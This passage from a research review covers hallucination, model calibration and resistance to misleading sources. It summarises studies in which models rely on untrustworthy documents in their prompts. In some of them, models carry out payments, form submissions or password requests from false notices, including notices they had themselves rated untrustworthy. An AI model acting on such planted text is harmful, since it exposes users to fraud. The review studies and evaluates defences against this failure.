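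Kalai and colleagues blame test scoring for much of the hallucination that remains after post-training. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Suppose a model can answer 70 of 100 questions and has a one-in-five chance on each of the other 30. It would score 70 if it abstained on those 30 and 76 on average if it guessed. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined used this kind of scoring.

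Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points. The model that guesses would then score 4 on average, while the one that abstains would still score 70. They want existing benchmarks to adopt the rule, because a few extra hallucination tests would not outweigh the many tests that reward guessing.

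The argument about incentives is convincing, but the 2025 paper supports it by analysing scoring rules, not by training models under different ones, so it doesn't show how much hallucination a change in scoring would remove. These incentives are also separate from the corpus, so a developer could train on excellent sources and then undo some of the benefit by rewarding guesses.

### Exposure in the corpus and confidence

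Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, checked how confidence relates to what a model has read. They used the post-trained versions of Olmo 2, whose corpus is public, and searched the corpus for the names of people, places and concepts. They then wrote multiple-choice questions about names that appeared very often and names that appeared exactly once. The models also judged whether their own answers were right. This table gives results in percent for the smallest and largest models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters:

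| Model | Name in corpus | Accuracy | Average answer probability | Self-check accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Very often | 86.5 | 72.8 | 25.4 |
| 7B | Once | 53.6 | 42.1 | 43.2 |
| 32B | Very often | 92.2 | 60.2 | 92.3 |
| 32B | Once | 68.2 | 48.1 | 67.0 |

Both models were less accurate on questions about rare names and gave their answers lower probabilities, so their confidence partly reflected how often they had seen the names. The probabilities are adjusted for answer length and aren't on the same scale as accuracy, so the gap between the two columns is not a calibration error. Questions about famous names may also be easier for reasons other than frequency.

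The self-check results are less impressive than they look. A model that marked all its answers as right would have a self-check accuracy equal to its answer accuracy, and the 32B model's two figures are almost equal. The 7B model seems to have marked most of its answers as wrong. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for the balance of right and wrong answers.

The models' internal activity contained more information about whether their answers were right than their self-checks did. For names that appeared once in the corpus, a linear classifier trained on the 7B model's activity scored 84.3% at telling right answers from wrong ones. A single appearance may therefore be enough for a model's activity to contain a usable signal of whether its answer is right, even if the answer doesn't express it.

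Ye and colleagues also tested the models on events after their release. The 32B model's self-checks were right about 54% of the time on these questions, compared with 80% to 84% on material from the corpus. The drop is partly due to how the researchers chose the questions. They removed every question that any of the models answered correctly in open-ended form. The remaining questions were unusually hard, and the model could no longer score well by calling most of its answers right.

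Asking the models to reason step by step did not help. On one set of new events, the 7B model's average answer probability rose from 28.2% to 52.8%, while its accuracy fell from 33.9% to 31.7%. Part of the rise may come from the written reasoning, since Kim and Kang found that the text before an answer can greatly change the answer's probability.

### Experiments that vary the sources

No one appears to have trained language models on different selections of sources and published an ECE for each. The closest work is *The Magic Correlations* (2026), in which Fan, Paparas and colleagues pretrained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material. The web text came from RefinedWeb, DCLM or the educational pages in FineWeb-Edu.

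Their measure was the correlation between a model's accuracy and its average confidence across a group of benchmarks. This shows whether confidence is higher on the benchmarks where the model does better, but not whether confidence matches accuracy. A model that was 20 percentage points too confident on every benchmark would have a correlation of 1.

On tests of whether one sentence follows from another, using FineWeb-Edu instead of RefinedWeb raised the small model's accuracy by 5 points, while the correlation fell from 0.68 to −0.12. In the larger model, accuracy fell by 4.4 points and the correlation rose by 0.16. Each of these correlations covers only four benchmarks, so a change on one could shift it substantially. On science questions, FineWeb-Edu raised accuracy by 2.1 and 2.5 points at the two sizes, and the correlation was slightly lower.

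Fan and colleagues then gave every model the same fine-tuning on example answers. In the small models, the corpora that produced higher confidence before fine-tuning mostly still did so afterwards, with an average correlation of about 0.7 between the two stages. In the larger models, the average correlation was only about 0.4. Source selection may therefore affect confidence less, or differently, in the assistant that people use than in the base model.

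Ye and colleagues compared questions drawn from academic papers with questions drawn from web text. The 32B model answered 83.0% of the academic questions and 80.2% of the web questions correctly, with average answer probabilities of 57.1% and 54.2%. But the same model had read both kinds of text, and the questions were different, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effects of training on papers alone. The runs by Fan and colleagues could provide more direct evidence, because the researchers computed the probability of the chosen answer on every question. Calculating an ECE requires only those probabilities and a record of which answers were right.

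## Misleading text in the prompt and training in source reliability

Filtering the training corpus doesn't keep false text out of the messages and web pages in a model's prompt, but the choice of training text might still affect whether the model relies on that false text.

### The SMeL Test

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, examined whether language models disregard untrustworthy sources when told to. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so no model could know the answers from its training. The documents imitated seven sources: Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times, Wikipedia, Reddit, 4chan, a fan fiction site and unattributed conspiracy writing. The prompts labelled documents by source, added some irrelevant web pages, and warned the model to discard anything untrustworthy. The test has three tasks:

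- **Ignoring a dubious source:** only an unreliable document answers the question, so the model should say that it doesn't know.
- **Resolving a contradiction:** a reliable and an unreliable document disagree, for example on whether an agency's budget is $11 billion or $9.5 billion. The model should give the reliable answer.
- **Filtering a summary:** a reliable and an unreliable document each contain a different fact. The model should leave the unreliable document's fact out of its summary.

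This table gives some of the error rates, in percent:

| Task | Documents | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | Fan fiction | 99.8 | 71.3 | 99.8 |
| Contradiction | Britannica, fan fiction | 24.3 | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| Contradiction | Britannica, Reddit | 27.7 | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| Summary | Britannica, fan fiction | 29.5 | 6.7 | 48.7 |
| Summary | Britannica, Reddit | 60.2 | 57.3 | 60.8 |

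No model fully kept untrustworthy sources out of its summaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but its error rate ranged from 4.7% to 67.3%, depending on the pair of sources. OpenAI's o3 nearly always chose the reliable answer when Britannica and a short story disagreed, yet it used the story's claim in almost half its summaries. Models seem more likely to repeat an unreliable claim when nothing in the prompt contradicts it. Larger models in the Llama and Gemma families did not consistently outperform smaller ones.

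The test measures whether a model relies on a poor source, which isn't the same as repeating a falsehood. The highest error rates for summaries involve Reddit, which Ahdritz and Kleiman class as potentially trustworthy. They also count "I don't know" as an error when scoring contradictions. In a version with real news articles, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error rate of 24% and abstained 22% of the time, so it probably gave few false answers.

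When asked directly, the models could say which sources were better. Their main failure was in using that judgment. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) credits another benchmark, Learn2Discern, with separating the failure to judge a source's reliability correctly from the failure to act on a correct judgment.

The models in the SMeL Test are now old, but related tests from 2026 found similar failures. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six models reliably criticised claims containing impossible statistics when they saw each claim alone. When the same claim appeared in one of four sources, they chose that source as the most credible 76% to 100% of the time. If that source gave only a minimal version of the claim, they chose it 7% to 36% of the time.

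Another experiment, in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), told two reasoning models exactly how reliable a piece of advice was. The prompt for a four-option exam question said that a predictor was right with probability r and otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random. By Bayes' rule, its advice should multiply the odds of the suggested option by

3r / (1 − r)

At r = 0.25 this equals 1, so the advice is uninformative, and at r = 0 the advice rules out the suggested option. Both models still shifted substantially towards that option in both cases. They also shifted more on average at r = 0.01 than at r = 0.05, so they were not just applying a weaker version of the rule.

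These tests did not vary the training text, so they can't show that the corpus causes the failure. Ahdritz and Kleiman suspect that the corpus contributes, because developers usually train models on documents without labeling their sources. They suggest adding source labels during pretraining, but did not test this.

### Learning which source to trust

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can learn that one source is more reliable than another. They fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on questions about famous people, with the names replaced by meaningless aliases. Separate training examples defined the aliases in a form such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a random tag that stands for a source.

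The training answers matched the named person when an alias was defined with one tag (for example, "xyz" had been a queen), but never when it was defined with another. The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases with both tags, without any questions. When asked about the new aliases, the model relied more on definitions with the reliable tag, although nothing in the second round of training had rewarded this.

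The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs. It first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and was larger in bigger models. In one test, however, the model did better on aliases defined with a new tag than on those defined with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this result. The model may have learned mainly to discount the unreliable source.

A model that learns to trust a label can also learn the errors in text that carries it. When 95% of the definitions tagged as reliable were true, the model absorbed the false ones more than it absorbed true definitions tagged as unreliable. If the same happens in pretraining, a label that marks respected journals could make the errors in those journals more harmful.

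Most of these experiments concern what a model learns from training text, but in one variation the researchers put each definition in the prompt, directly before the question. The model learned to use definitions with the reliable tag and ignore those with the unreliable one, even for aliases it had never seen. This is direct evidence that training can teach a model to resist misleading text in a prompt. However, the training examples demonstrated exactly this behaviour, and the tags were always accurate, whereas a misleading web page can be written in the same style as a reliable one.

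### Junk data and web addresses

Source labels may have other benefits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how these labels affect how much knowledge a model stores. They trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people and estimated how many bits of biographical information each model stored per parameter. When a fact appeared 100 times in training, the models stored about one bit per parameter.

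The researchers then made seven eighths of the training text "junk": biographies of 100 million other invented people, most of whom appeared at most once. The models stored only a twentieth as much from the useful biographies as they had without junk, even though each still appeared 100 times. When a special token marked the start of every useful biography, they stored half as much as they had without junk. Even with the token, each fact had to appear 300 times for the models to store as much as they had from 100 appearances without junk. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to a domain name such as wikipedia.org, and conclude that a model can learn on its own which domains contain knowledge worth storing.

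The junk text in the experiment was useless but not false, since it never contradicted the useful biographies. The experiment therefore shows that labels can keep junk from crowding out useful facts, but it doesn't measure a model's resistance to false statements in training or in a prompt.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the domain name from each document's real web address before its text for the first 90% of training. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without addresses. They did not train the model to predict the addresses.

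A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens of text with addresses averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for a model trained on the same text without them. The standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average, so adding addresses cut the data required by a third. Addresses also raised the TruthfulQA score from 35.2% to 38.5%, but training the standard model for longer achieved most of that gain, raising its score to 37.8%. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment once.

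Random strings worked as well as the real addresses, as long as each site always had the same string. The benefit in ordinary use therefore came from grouping documents by source and did not depend on information about a site's reputation.

A web address in the prompt could still affect the model's output after training. With no worked examples in the prompt, accuracy on common-sense questions was 53.6% when the prompt began with 4chan's address and 60.9% when it began with a trivia site's. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address reduced toxic output. Invented addresses, such as factquizmaster.com, also improved some scores. This sensitivity could be a weakness if someone put a respectable address on a misleading page, but Gao and colleagues did not test misleading prompts.

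Training with labels may also make a model worse at working without them. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested this on text generated from artificial grammars. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring the hidden properties of a text from a short passage. If this carries over to natural language, such a model might be worse at recognising an unreliable source from a few unlabelled sentences.

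### Discrimination and response bias

A model that rejects more false messages after training may have become better at telling true from false, or it may simply reject more of everything. Psychologists call the ability to tell true from false discrimination, and a general tendency to accept or reject response bias. Suppose an assistant checks 100 genuine and 100 false messages:

| Assistant | Genuine accepted | False accepted | Discrimination, d′ | Response bias, c |
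|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 40 | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| More sceptical | 60 | 20 | 1.09 | +0.29 |
| Better at discrimination | 80 | 20 | 1.68 | 0.00 |

The last two assistants accept equally few false messages, but the sceptical one also rejects 20 more genuine ones than the original did. The two measures are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

where H is the share of genuine messages accepted, F is the share of false ones accepted, and z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve below which a share p of the curve lies. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher c means more scepticism. When a model gives ratings instead of yes-or-no decisions, researchers can measure discrimination by AUROC.

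In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that prompts often changed scepticism without improving discrimination. Reading an unrelated message before the test raised Llama 3.1 8B's c by 0.28, while its AUROC stayed at about 0.67. But a weak AUROC is not much of a failure on this test, because the supposedly misleading texts were mostly accurate. The researchers checked 150 of them and found none that was demonstrably false.

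### Training on false and genuine notices

To test behaviour, Kanaan and colleagues wrote 196 false notices requesting payments, passwords or changes of plan, and a genuine counterpart for each. Five models first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. A simulated user then asked them to carry out the requested action with tools that could send a payment, submit a form, share a message or add a calendar event.

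The models often acted on notices they had just rated as untrustworthy. The share of notices rated 3 or less that they acted on ranged from 27% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 99% for Qwen3-14B. Harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average when the models were not asked for a rating, so asking for one was a partial defence.

Some of these failures occurred more because the model obeyed the user than because it believed the notice. When the user only forwarded the message and left the decision to the model, harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level. Some notices also concerned schedules or locations that the model could not check.

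The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on 249 false notices, each followed by a refusal, and 249 genuine ones, each followed by the requested action. A control received the same amount of training on genuine notices alone. They tested the models on 204 real attacks, taken from fact-checked claims and scam text messages, and on 203 genuine requests. They ran each kind of training three times.

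This table gives the average results when the models rated credibility first. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates using the formulas above, treating an action as acceptance.

| Model and training | Harmful action | Correct genuine action | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 77.5% | 97.5% | 1.20 | −1.36 |
| Llama, genuine only | 97.2% | 99.5% | 0.66 | −2.24 |
| Llama, false and genuine | 27.3% | 96.6% | 2.43 | −0.61 |
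| Llama, false and genuine, plus warning | 12.9% | 76.0% | 1.84 | +0.21 |
| Gemma, none | 86.8% | 97.5% | 0.84 | −1.54 |
| Gemma, genuine only | 98.7% | 99.3% | 0.23 | −2.34 |
| Gemma, false and genuine | 15.5% | 83.9% | 2.01 | +0.01 |
| Gemma, false and genuine, plus warning | 7.4% | 71.6% | 2.02 | +0.44 |

Training on both kinds of notice improved discrimination in both models. Llama's harmful actions fell by 50 percentage points, while its correct actions on genuine requests fell by only one. Gemma's harmful actions fell further, but it also refused many more genuine requests.

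The warning given to the trained models included an example of a misleading claim and explained how to resist it. It reduced harmful actions further, but only by making the models more sceptical. Gemma's discrimination stayed the same and Llama's got worse. Kanaan and colleagues advise against combining the warning with the training.

Protection was weaker without the rating question. Llama acted on 70.9% of the attacks after training on both kinds of notice, down from 92.2% before training, but the result varied so much between runs that the difference from the control could be due to chance. Gemma acted on 43.8%, down from 93.6%, and still carried out 99% of genuine requests.

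It's also unclear what the models learned to recognise. In the training pair that the researchers publish in full, the false notice sets a same-day deadline and threatens students with the loss of financial aid, while the genuine one mentions registration for a volunteer fair. A model could tell these apart by their urgency without judging whether either is true. A model that learned to do this might refuse a genuine notice about an urgent deadline.

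### Briefings on persuasion techniques

A prompt can also describe how misinformation persuades people. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o label the persuasion techniques in 214,646 fact-checked claims, and sorted the techniques into 13 groups, such as appeals to authority or fear. They then described these groups to GPT-4o-mini and asked it to rate the believability of 240 false and 40 true claims on a scale from 1 to 7. The claims were about events after the model's training data ended.

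Without a briefing, the model rated true claims 0.77 points higher than false ones on average. The gap was 1.61 points with the briefing and 2.06 points when the researchers added a reminder that persuasive language doesn't make a claim false. The full briefing raised the model's ratings of true claims and lowered its ratings of false ones, so the model did not just become more sceptical.

The reminder seems to have helped GPT-4o-mini less than the gap suggests. AUROC rose from 0.68 without a briefing to 0.81–0.82 with one, whether or not the briefing included the reminder. But for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the reminder was essential. On claims about which the model reported no factual knowledge, the briefing alone reduced the gap from 0.88 to 0.44 points, because the model doubted true claims more. With the reminder, the gap rose to 1.96.

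GPT-4o wrote all the false claims, while the researchers compiled the true ones from news reports and official sources. The briefed models may therefore have partly detected a difference in writing style. In an experiment with 749 people, the full briefing had no significant effect on the average gap, although it helped with unfamiliar claims.

A briefing is cheaper than the fine-tuning by Kanaan and colleagues and needs no access to a model's weights. But Guo and colleagues measured ratings, not actions. In the tests with tools, warnings improved the ratings of all five models, yet Qwen3-14B acted on almost as many false notices as before.

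### A corpus without misinformation

Removing misinformation from a corpus would probably help a model reject false claims about subjects it knows, because it would have learned fewer falsehoods. It would do little for claims about new events or private matters, such as a notice that a school has closed. The model has to judge such claims by their source and wording, and it may learn to do that less well if it has seen few unreliable documents. Toxicity filtering similarly made models worse at recognising toxic text. Misinformation may be different, because a false statement can look exactly like a true one.

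The closest evidence from training is the control in *Beyond Belief*, where both models acted on more attacks after fine-tuning on genuine notices alone than they had before. However, those notices never included a reason to refuse, so the training may have taught the models to carry out every request. The fine-tuning also came after pretraining, which had already exposed the models to plenty of misinformation.

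A corpus limited to reliable sources could still contain examples of misinformation, because fact-checks, corrections and research on propaganda quote false claims and identify them as false. Relying on these quotations may be safer than keeping the original pages and labelling them unreliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that their model absorbed false definitions to some extent even when a tag marked them as unreliable.

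None of these experiments tested this in pretraining. Researchers could do so directly by pretraining matched models on corpora with misinformation removed, left unlabelled, labelled by source, or quoted only in fact-checks. They would then give every model the same misleading prompts along with genuine ones, since a model that rejected everything would otherwise look the most resistant.
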